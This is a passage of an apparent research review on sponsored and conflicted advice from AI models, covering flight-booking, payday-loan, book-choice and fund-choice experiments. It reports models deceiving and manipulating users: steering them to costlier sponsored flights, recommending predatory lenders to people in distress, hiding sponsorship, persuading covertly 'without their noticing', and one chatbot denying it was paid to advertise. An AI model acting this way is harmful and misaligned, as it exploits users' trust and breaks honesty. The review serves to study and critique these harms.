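| Suggested a payday lender to someone short of money | over 60% | 71% | over 60% | 0–1% |

Wu and colleagues varied the wording of the system prompt and found no statistically significant difference in the results. One version asked the model to prioritise displaying the sponsors' flights, another asked it to guide customers towards buying them, and a third said that company guidelines recommended favouring them.

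They report no trials without any request, so they didn't measure the baseline in Qiu and Mei's formula, though it is probably close to zero for a capable model. The prompt for a direct answer told the model to add nothing to its suggestion, whereas a real booking assistant could usually mention the cheaper flight as well.

### Richer and poorer travellers

The prompt also described the traveller. Richer travellers included neurosurgeons and partners in consulting firms, while poorer ones included fast-food and warehouse workers. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer travellers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

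The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The introduction gives rates of 74% for richer travellers and 27% for poorer ones, the main results give 0% for poorer travellers, and an appendix gives 65% and 8%. Only the appendix figures fit both the reported average of 37% and the reported gap of 57 points, so they are probably correct.

Income may not explain the whole gap. The richer travellers were going to Mumbai for a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, and the poorer ones for a family emergency or a crisis at work. A model might treat someone rushing to help a relative differently from someone on holiday, whatever they earn. However, the models also responded strongly to wealth when the prompt stated it as a sum of money.

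A surgeon who takes the expensive flight gets almost nothing for the $750, even though a surgeon can easily afford it. The sponsors were random, so the models were as likely to promote a worse airline as a better one.

Reasoning before answering widened the gap between richer and poorer travellers. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 18 percentage points for richer travellers and lowered it by 9 for poorer ones, though the second change was within the margin of error. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception. It never recommended the sponsored flight to richer travellers when using extended thinking, but its average implies that it did so well over half the time without it.

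Larger and newer models treated travellers better in the Claude and Gemini families, and modestly better in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger and newer models favoured the sponsors more, especially with richer travellers.

### How the models weighed the traveller against the company

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the traveller had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website's commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

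log-odds of the sponsored flight = a + β · (c₀ − c₁) / w + γ · r · c₁

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight to the probability that it recommends the other one. The intercept, a, measures the model's tendency to favour the sponsor under average conditions.

The next term subtracts the sponsored fare, c₁, from the cheaper fare, c₀, and divides the result by the traveller's wealth, w. With fares of $600 and $1,350, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. The term is negative because the sponsored flight costs more, so a model with a large β recommends that flight less often when the extra cost is a larger share of the traveller's wealth.

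The last term is the company's commission, which is the rate r times the sponsored fare, or $135 at 10%. A model with a large γ favours the sponsor more when the commission is higher. Wu and colleagues rescaled the last two terms by how much each varied in the experiment, which makes β and γ comparable.

The formula's intercept is in log-odds, but the published intercepts must be probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, and they nearly match the intercepts that the paper labels as probabilities in a simpler version of the formula. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the intercept and both weights are zero. If this intercept were in log-odds, the model would have a 50% chance of recommending the sponsored flight in every trial, and the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the formula fits, would be −0.69. The paper reports 0.00, which is possible only if the model made practically the same choice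 every time.

GPT-5.1 with reasoning recommends the sponsored flight 33% of the time under average conditions (intercept = 0.33). The rate falls to about 18% if the traveller's loss relative to wealth rises by one standard deviation (β = 0.81), and increases to about 41% if the commission rises by one standard deviation (γ = 0.35).

Most models gave more weight to the traveller than to the commission, and many barely responded to the commission. The weights warrant some caution because, for many models, the formula predicts choices only slightly better than a constant rate would. They also mean little for a model that nearly always picks the sponsor, such as Grok-3 without reasoning, which has a γ of 229.

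*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments in May 2026, running GPT-3.5 100 times for each combination of wealth and commission. The model's recommendations varied much more with the traveller's wealth than with the commission. For a traveller with $500, it recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time when the commission was 1% and 10% of the time when the commission was 20%. For a traveller with $200,000, the rates were 93% and 90%.

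The language models acted mainly on the request to favour sponsors, and the size of the payment made little difference. Human advisers respond more to the size of the payment. In the economic model of commission, a larger payment changes more recommendations, and the brokers who sold inferior bonds typically earned more for doing so. A rule that cut commissions from 20% to 1% could therefore improve a broker's advice but leave a language model's unchanged, unless the operator deleted the request in response.

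On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time even when the traveller could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when the traveller could afford neither.

### Alternatives nobody asked for

In another test, the traveller asked to book a flight they had already chosen, with an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsor's flight anyway. Every model did so at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The paper's figures for Claude 4.5 Opus conflict again. The text gives 28% for poorer travellers and 50% for richer ones, but the detailed results range from 56% to 90%.

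Customers may welcome an alternative, but the sponsored flight cost about twice as much. Because the sponsors were random, an impartial assistant would call the sponsored flight better at most half the time, and less often once it considered the price. When they mentioned the flight, Grok 4.1 Fast called it better in about 95% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in almost none.

The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but the models misled by omission. On average, they left out the price in 21% of cases, mostly because of older models such as GPT-3.5, and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65%.

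Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsors the most but disclosed the sponsorship in nearly two-thirds of cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it. A company that chose a model because it promoted sponsors less could therefore end up with one that rarely discloses them.

### Study services and payday loans

In the last tests, the researchers replaced the booking website with a general assistant. They asked it in the system prompt to promote sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The sponsors were Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, which sell help with schoolwork, and the user asked for help with a maths problem.

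All the models solved the problem themselves, so none held back an answer to send the user to a sponsor. Several also advertised a study service, although the user no longer needed one. Reasoning often made this more common, raising the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13% to 74%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper gives 39% in one place and 31% in another.

The payday loan test was more serious. Users said, for instance, that they were a few hundred dollars short on rent, could not afford a brother's insulin or had gambled away their savings. The sponsors were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make expensive short-term loans. Nine of the ten models suggested these lenders in more than 60% of conversations, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next did so in every conversation when they used little or no reasoning. The tenth model, Claude 4.5 Opus, suggested them in at most 1%.

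### Repeating the tests on other models

*Just Ask for a Table* ran the same tests on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten favoured sponsors more with richer travellers, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

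The researchers first tried to rebuild the experiment from the published description alone, and made three errors that produced no warning:

1. They used another language model as a judge to classify the answers, but limited it to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A judge that reasoned first used up the limit and returned nothing. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when it should have been about 65%.
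2. Some models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored a blank answer, so sponsored alternatives seemed rarer than they were.
3. The judge could read the models' private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared because the models were repeating their instructions. The judge took this for disclosure to the user and found concealment in only 3% of cases. In the final results for the open models it was 72%.

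Someone who made only the first error would have concluded that models mostly ignore sponsors, while someone who made only the third would have concluded that models are almost always open about sponsorship.

Even with these errors fixed, three judges classifying the same 1,000 answers from the open models put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship. A single percentage from such a test is therefore less reliable than a comparison between two conditions classified by the same judge.

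The paper also describes its intercept for GPT-3.5, 0.81, as within a few points of the original study's 0.86, but the two figures are in different units. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, while the 0.86 is already a probability. The difference is therefore 17 percentage points, though the two formulas also treated wealth differently. The reproduction confirms the main patterns better than it confirms the exact rates.

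It found even higher rates of payday lending suggestions, at 96% for the open models and in all 200 conversations for the two OpenAI models. But it counted any answer that mentioned a lender's name or the words "payday loan", even if the answer warned against them. The researchers checked 30 answers and estimated that this inflated the rates by less than 2%, but 30 answers are too few to support such a precise estimate.

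### Asking for a comparison table

The most practical result concerns what users can do. The researchers tried adding four short requests to the traveller's message without changing the system prompt. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| What the traveller added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
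| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

All three judges agreed closely on these reductions. Asking the model to play an independent adviser worked least reliably, and had no effect on gemma-4-E4B-it, one of Google's small models.

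*Just Ask for a Table* attributes the improvement to the neutral table, which makes the price difference hard to overlook. But the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The researchers did not test a request for a table alone, so it is unclear how much the table contributed.

The request also relies on the model having seen a fair list. If the booking site's search had already dropped the cheaper flight, the table would omit it too. Choosing the cheapest option makes sense for two nearly identical flights, but it is a poor way to choose a surgeon or a pension.

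Payday loans pose a different problem from the flight test, where the model already had the good option and the table only had to draw attention to it. Someone who needs $300 for rent may get a table of two predatory lenders and choose the cheaper one. The best option may be a payment plan with the landlord or no loan at all, which a comparison of lenders would not include. Someone in urgent need is also less likely to shop around.

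The researchers conclude that only safety training can prevent these recommendations. This is an inference, because they tried the four requests only with flights. A request to list every way of raising the money, including free ones, might work better. The near-zero rate for Claude 4.5 Opus suggests that training can work, though an operator could also reject such sponsors.

### Telling the model whom to serve

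Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the models from the operator's side by adding a sentence to the end of the system prompt. The sentence told the model to act only in the customer's interest, only in the website's interest, or equally in both.

Most models changed their recommendations in the intended direction, but many did so only partly. By contrast, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight much more often after any of the three sentences in all but one case, often more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often whichever sentence it received. The paper doesn't explain either result.

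It reports that DeepSeek-R1's rates ranged from 3% to 50% for richer travellers and from 51% to 99% for poorer ones. This is the reverse of the model's behaviour in the main test, so the two groups may have been swapped in the text.

In the reproduction, GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% when the operator told it to serve only the customer, and to zero when the traveller asked for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* concludes that a short request from the user can achieve more than a full rewrite of the system prompt. The comparison is unfair to the operator, because the sentence about serving the customer came after the request to favour sponsors, which was still in the prompt. An operator that really wanted to protect customers would delete that request. The user's message also gave the model a precise rule, while the operator's instruction mentioned only the customer's best interests.

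Still, the result suggests that a general promise may not be an adequate safeguard. A company could truthfully tell a regulator that its system prompt includes an instruction to serve only the customer, even if the same prompt also lists sponsors and the model recommends them nine times in ten.

### Were the models just following instructions?

The most common objection to these tests is that the models did as they were told. The travel writer Gary Leff raises it in a View from the Wing post, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, and adds that following instructions is good for AI safety. He also notes that the travellers never asked about sponsorship, and that the more expensive flight to Mumbai is sometimes the better one.

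The instruction to favour sponsors cannot fully explain the results, because models given the same instruction behaved very differently. Developers do want models to follow an operator's reasonable instructions, and a shop may ask its assistant to promote certain brands. But this instruction was mild enough to follow in part. A model could list the sponsor first and still recommend the cheaper flight, at least when the prompt let it say more than one thing.

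The payday loan test is the best answer to the objection. Its system prompt told models to promote the lenders only if the user's benefit required it, so a model that never mentioned them would have followed its instructions. Most models promoted them anyway to someone who had gambled away their savings, so they either treated a predatory loan as helpful or ignored the condition.

Leff is right that none of this is evidence that ChatGPT steers its users towards advertisers, since OpenAI says it keeps its ad system separate from the answers. The tests apply more directly to booking sites, shops and other operators that write their own system prompts. They show how a model is likely to respond if an operator names its sponsors in the prompt, but they don't measure how many operators do so.

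OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to favour sponsors. Leff quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for people's relationship with ChatGPT. Losing customers' trust would do less harm to a booking site that they visit only twice a year.

Laboratory tests also differ from consumer products because researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface, which lets them write the system prompt and repeat a question easily. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 answers to shopping questions, compared these interfaces with the chatbots consumers use. For the same question, only 12% of the websites shown as sources were the same in both versions of ChatGPT, and 15% in both versions of Gemini. Recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated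 a question. Auditors therefore have to test the consumer product repeatedly to find out what consumers are told.

That audit also found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference for a product in 79% of the answers that recommended any, compared with 7% for Gemini. If payments influenced the answers, ChatGPT would present a sponsor's product as a definite recommendation more often than Gemini would.

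### Tests on newer models

The flight tests cover models released up to April 2026. Two studies from September 2026 use newer ones, but neither repeats the same experiment.

In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the assistant works for the buyer and has no instruction to favour anyone, so the conflict of interest comes from the shop. The researchers built nine online marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other promoted a random set of products through eight common techniques, including sponsored positions, biased rankings and fees that appear late in the purchase. In every task, exactly one product best met the buyer's requirements, and the shop never promoted it.

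Across five model families, the assistants bought the best product 79% of the time in the neutral shops and 17% in the others. The strongest model in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91% to 54%. On a set of general shopping tasks, sponsored positions alone lowered its rate from 100% to 63%.

The ads made products easier to find and also influenced what the assistants bought. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results, the assistants looked at it in all 60 trials, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none.

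With all eight techniques active, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its rate on those shopping tasks from 52% to 90%. But this improvement disappeared in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. The model found the best product in 90% of neutral trials but in none of the 50 trials with the techniques active, where it always stopped at the first page. A procedure that made it settle the buyer's goals before browsing and check its choice before paying raised its success rate with the techniques active to 80%.

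A user's own assistant can therefore give conflicted advice without any commission or instruction to favour sponsors, because the shop's conflict of interest carries over into its advice. The assistant's system prompt names no sponsors, so the conflict cannot be removed by deleting them there.

The other study examines whether a commercial instruction can influence a buyer's choice through the questions an assistant asks. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, another sounds better, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, a buyer who cares most about sound may truthfully say comfort and get the comfortable pair.

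In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), GPT-6 Sol wrote questions for a simulated buyer to answer, then made a recommendation in a separate session with no information about sponsors. Telling the model in the question-writing session that the platform would benefit from one of the products, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of the 40 recommendations. Explicitly telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the share of recommendations for the sponsored product from 40% to 70%.

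The unchanged recommendations are encouraging, but they come from only 40 artificial cases. A model that asks fair questions might also still favour a sponsor if it were told about the sponsorship when making the recommendation. One-sided questions would be hard to catch, since another model judged 20 of the recommendations that followed them and found every one consistent with what the buyer had said. An auditor would have to look at the questions as well as the final answer to detect the bias.

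### Recommending the developer's own products

Developers say that their models should not favour the companies that made them. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), say that the company doesn't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. OpenAI's equivalent document forbids steering users through selective emphasis or omission. *Corporate Loyalty* nonetheless reports that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than those of other companies.

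The measured effect is smaller for product recommendations. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with performance on standard tests. All three companies' models ranked their own products higher than the test results justified, by an average of 0.2 positions, equivalent to one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models did this most. Some of the difference might be defensible, because test scores are an imperfect guide to which product suits a user.

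Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models answer differently when a question involves their own developer. On a question about a possible AI bubble, Gemini 3.1 Pro was biased against its developer, Google, largely because it considered specific risks to the company, such as AI search reducing its advertising revenue. Claude models usually mentioned the conflict of interest when their answers were biased, but in a significant share of cases they did not.

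Part of the cause may be that a model has learned, or been told, who made it. In 72 experiments, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whatever they identified as themselves, and that this identification caused the preference.

Coding assistants provide the clearest evidence that a product's design can create such a preference. They often have to choose an AI company's software kit when they write a program. *The Quiet Bundling* gave 25 programming tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Claude Code chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. The choice matters commercially because a company normally earns money whenever a program built with its kit uses one of its models.

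When the researchers falsely described the competitor's kit as faster and better documented, Codex usually switched, but Claude Code chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time. On the same tasks outside Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's kit only 22% of the time, and 16% when the researchers praised the competitor's.

The difference therefore came from the instructions and tools that Anthropic had built into Claude Code. In its reasoning, the model cited a description of when to use a built-in guide to Anthropic's kit as grounds for preferring Anthropic, although the description contained no instruction to do so. Anthropic may not have intended this, and someone who already pays for Claude Code may find a second Anthropic product convenient. But a test of the model alone would not have shown this preference and would have suggested that Claude leaned towards OpenAI.

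## What sponsored AI advice does to people's choices

Sponsored recommendations do little harm if customers ignore them. The tests in the previous section mostly measured what models recommend to imaginary travellers, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what real people choose. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked.

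The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and designated them as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest used a chatbot running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored.

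| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

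The position of the sponsored books had little effect on people's choices by itself. People chose sponsored books only 4 percentage points more often with the neutral chatbot than with the search page, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the rate rose by another 34 points. The sponsored books appeared in the same place, so the increase came from what the chatbot wrote about them.

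This finding seems to conflict with the airline screens, where travel agents chose the first flight listed more than half the time. The results may differ because a reader can easily look at five books, and tastes in books vary more than tastes in departure times. All five books also closely matched the request. The study did not test what happens when a seller pays to get a poor match onto the list or push a better one off it.

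If the result holds for other products, a sponsored agent that can argue for its product, like those OpenAI is testing, would influence users much more than an ad that is only placed prominently.

### How the models persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues found that models told to persuade nearly always described sponsored books more favourably than the catalogue did, but seldom did so for other books. The models also wrote, on average, 67 more words about each sponsored book and more often linked it to the reader's tastes. They tended to describe other books flatly or warn that the reader might not like them.

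People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had cast doubt on the alternatives or said little about them. Praise was so common that the researchers could not tell how much it mattered. These findings are only correlations, because each model chose its tactics to suit the conversation. The models rarely contradicted the catalogue, so a regulator checking only for false statements would have found little wrong.

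The five models in Salvi and colleagues' book study were about equally persuasive, whereas the models in Wu and colleagues' flight test differed greatly. The flight test used a mild request that would cost the traveller hundreds of dollars, while the book study used an explicit instruction, and a sponsored book did the reader no obvious harm. A model that resists a mild request may still follow a firm one. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition of the book study, so it could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points between models.

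### Labels and concealment

The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Labels may help somewhat, but most of the influence remained. The comparison is a little less secure because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

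In a survey after the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade people openly, only 22% noticed bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen that a book was sponsored without concluding that the chatbot's advice about it was biased. The score of 35.1% with labels therefore doesn't mean that about two-thirds of people missed the labels.

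Noticing that an AI is steering them may not be enough to protect people. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. They estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if GPT-4 had promoted it instead. The effect was weaker among the 61% who noticed the steering, but still significant. Similarly, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warning people about a flattering chatbot slightly lowered their trust in it without making it less influential.

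With open persuasion, people chose sponsored books 41 percentage points more often than the 20% expected by chance, and with hidden persuasion, 21 points more often. A company that hid its persuasion would therefore lose about half the effect, but few of its customers would realise that it was promoting anything.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had genuinely convinced people, because otherwise they would have given up the sponsored books more often.

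The evidence that sponsored AI advice changes people's choices is weak, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. The models influenced a choice that most participants didn't care much about, and might have had less influence on the choice of a laptop or a pension.

The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book barely changed in the search group. It fell by about 3 points with the neutral chatbot and about 5 points in each group the chatbot had tried to persuade. Roughly one in seven people in those groups who had kept a book now gave it up. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. They may have learned something new from the explanation, or disliked hearing that the study was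 about manipulation.

The 61% rate comes from a single shopping session for one kind of product, with a model explicitly instructed to persuade. An assistant without that instruction should have much less influence. But a real advertiser could promote each book to the readers most likely to want it, which might work better than choosing sponsors at random.

### When the promoted product is worse

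A reader who picks a sponsored novel may enjoy it as much as any other, so the book study can't show whether people end up worse off. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a dominated product instead. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index but charged different fees:

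- Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

For someone who invests x units per period, the final value is proportional to

0.91 × (x − 2) for Fund A, and 0.97 × (x − 6) for Fund B

An investor who puts in all 100 units gets 89.2 from Fund A and 91.2 from Fund B, each multiplied by the same market return. For an investor who puts in 40 units, Fund A is better, returning 34.6 compared with 33.0 from Fund B, before the same multiplication. The ranking changes at about 67 units. Because it doesn't depend on how the index performs, one fund is always worse for a given investor, regardless of their risk tolerance.

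Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Others could ask a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. The researchers randomly decided which fund each adviser would promote, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund:

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
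| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot could therefore help or harm people a great deal, depending on its instructions. When the researchers asked the same model to pick the better fund without telling it to promote one, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases.

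Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this made no measurable difference to the chatbot's influence. However, the disclosure didn't mention the size of the bonus or which fund would earn it, so investors could not tell which way to adjust.

Skill did not protect people either. Investors who put at least 67 units into the fund tended to know more about finance, and 88% of them chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those who invested less, 28% chose correctly without advice, and between 74% and 86% did so when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

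These results suggest that if sellers' payments determined which fund the chatbot promoted, it would have to promote the better fund more than about 54% of the time for investors to choose correctly more often than they would without advice. A chatbot that promoted whichever fund paid it more would fall below that threshold if the worse fund usually paid more, as the inferior bonds in Egan's study typically did.

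In this experiment, the chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people paid on commission. The evidence that it was more persuasive than financial advisers is weaker, because only 200 investors spoke to an adviser, and the difference when both promoted the worse fund could easily be due to chance. These advisers also dealt with strangers in a short text chat, whereas in practice an adviser may have known a client for years.

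The stakes were again low. Choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested the full amount only about 6 pence, given the experiment's fees and average returns. People might check the calculation more carefully for their own pension, although real investors also overlook fees that cost them far more.

### Ads inside everyday answers

People also use assistants for tasks unrelated to shopping, when they may be less alert to advertising. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*). They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and asked them to do tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Half of each group used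 GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

The chatbot mentioned advertised products about eight times per conversation on average. When one participant asked for help with a teacher's cover letter, it added that the teacher used the design service Canva to make classroom materials.

Participants rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads as more credible, helpful and convincing than its answers without ads. Some mistook links to advertisers for sources. The answers with ads were probably not better, since Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks.

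In the groups that saw ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that the mentions were ads. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

Labelling the ads lowered GPT-4o's ratings and made participants more sceptical. But about half of those who saw labelled ads did not notice the label, and only three or four people clicked on it. More participants asked the chatbot about the ads, but its answers were not always reliable. One participant complained, "It LIED to me," because the chatbot had denied that anyone was paying it to advertise.

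Opinions turned against the ads once the survey mentioned advertising. Many participants called them manipulative or intrusive, including some who had just given high ratings to chatbot answers containing ads. A company that measured satisfaction right after each answer would therefore miss much of this discontent.

The study's main weakness is its small sample, with only about 30 people for each combination of model and ad type. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a discussion at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, points out that the small sample makes some of the null findings less convincing. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of 25 percentage points between groups that small, so the study could have missed a large effect. Holtz, who disclosed paid work for OpenAI, also asks whether ordinary search ads would have produced the same results.

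The book study answers part of this criticism, since it had about 400 people in each condition and included a search page. But that page had no persuasive text, so the study doesn't show whether equally persuasive text would work as well outside a conversation.

### Spending more on the same kind of product

An assistant can also make people spend more without promoting any particular seller. For *The price of advice* (2025), Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group searched as usual. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer buyers towards more expensive products.

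Zac and Gal describe the results in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. People who used any of the assistants spent more than those who searched, and those with the customised version spent over €1 more on average. The products they bought had similar Amazon ratings. The assistants tended to suggest well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favoured best sellers. In one conversation, the customised assistant suggested that a buyer who wanted a black T-shirt might prefer something "a little more premium".

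Only the customised version resembles conflicted advice, since the researchers had not told the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini to raise spending. The results for the ordinary assistants are closer to the baseline in Qiu and Mei's formula, and suggest that even an unsponsored assistant may lead people to pay more for familiar brands.

Amazon ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. A more expensive T-shirt may last longer, as the assistant claimed in another conversation, but buyers who rate a shirt soon after it arrives can't yet know how long it will last. The extra spending did not result from greater trust, since the people who used an assistant trusted it less than the others trusted their search. They also found the task harder.

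### Evidence from real shopping

Browsing records show that people act on assistants' recommendations, though much less often than in the experiments. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the websites they later visited. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it, the chance that they searched for it within a week was 7.2%, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. The chance that they visited a retailer's page for the brand was 1.8%, up from 0.8%. Interest in similar brands that the answer did not name hardly changed.

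A second study, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), followed people to individual products at 20 large retailers between February and October 2026. Among people who had not visited the store in the past week, about 2 in 100 recommendations of a specific product led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in 100 in earlier weeks. Participants in the book study had to choose something, whereas most people who receive a recommendation apparently do not look at the product that day.

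Only 11% of store visits after a recommendation came through the assistant's link. More than half followed a web search, so the store could not tell from its records that an assistant was involved. The effect of sponsored advice is therefore harder to study than the effect of funds' payments to brokers, which researchers could match to the money each fund attracted.

Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how assistants affect people's browsing, and they did not publish how many people their data covered. They compared each person with themselves in earlier weeks, which rules out many differences between people, but someone who asks about running watches may already have planned to look at one. They also measured visits rather than purchases, and did not study sponsorship.

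*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations about possible purchases and found none in which the user reported buying anything afterwards. Some users may have bought something without returning to mention it, so these records don't show whether the advice affected what people bought.

Retailers can run more informative experiments. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which an online retailer randomly gave some of 44,614 customers with product questions access to an AI agent, while the others received an automatic reply that customer service was unavailable. The experiment tested whether the agent increased sales, not whether payments from sellers changed its advice. Iannelli and Ai suggest randomly varying which of several suitable products an assistant names. A retailer that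 did this with sponsored products could compare what people bought, how much they paid and how often they returned their purchases.

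## What disclosure of a payment changes

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by requiring disclosure, which leaves the product and the payment in place and changes only what the client knows. Disclosure protects the client only if the client notices it, understands that the payment could affect the advice, and discounts the advice by roughly the right amount. The duty to disclose must also not make the adviser's recommendations worse.

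Sponsored advice is hard to discount correctly because the label shows that a seller paid, but not how much the payment changed the advice. Suppose an assistant chooses between two flights that differ only in price, and the sponsor is equally likely to be the cheaper or the more expensive airline. If payment has no effect and the assistant picks the cheaper flight 95% of the time, a traveller can be 95% confident that a flight recommended as "sponsored" is the cheaper one. Now suppose the assistant always recommends the sponsor when its flight is cheaper, and 60% of the time when its flight is more expensive. The traveller sees the same label but should be only about 63% confident (1 ÷ 1.6).

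### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

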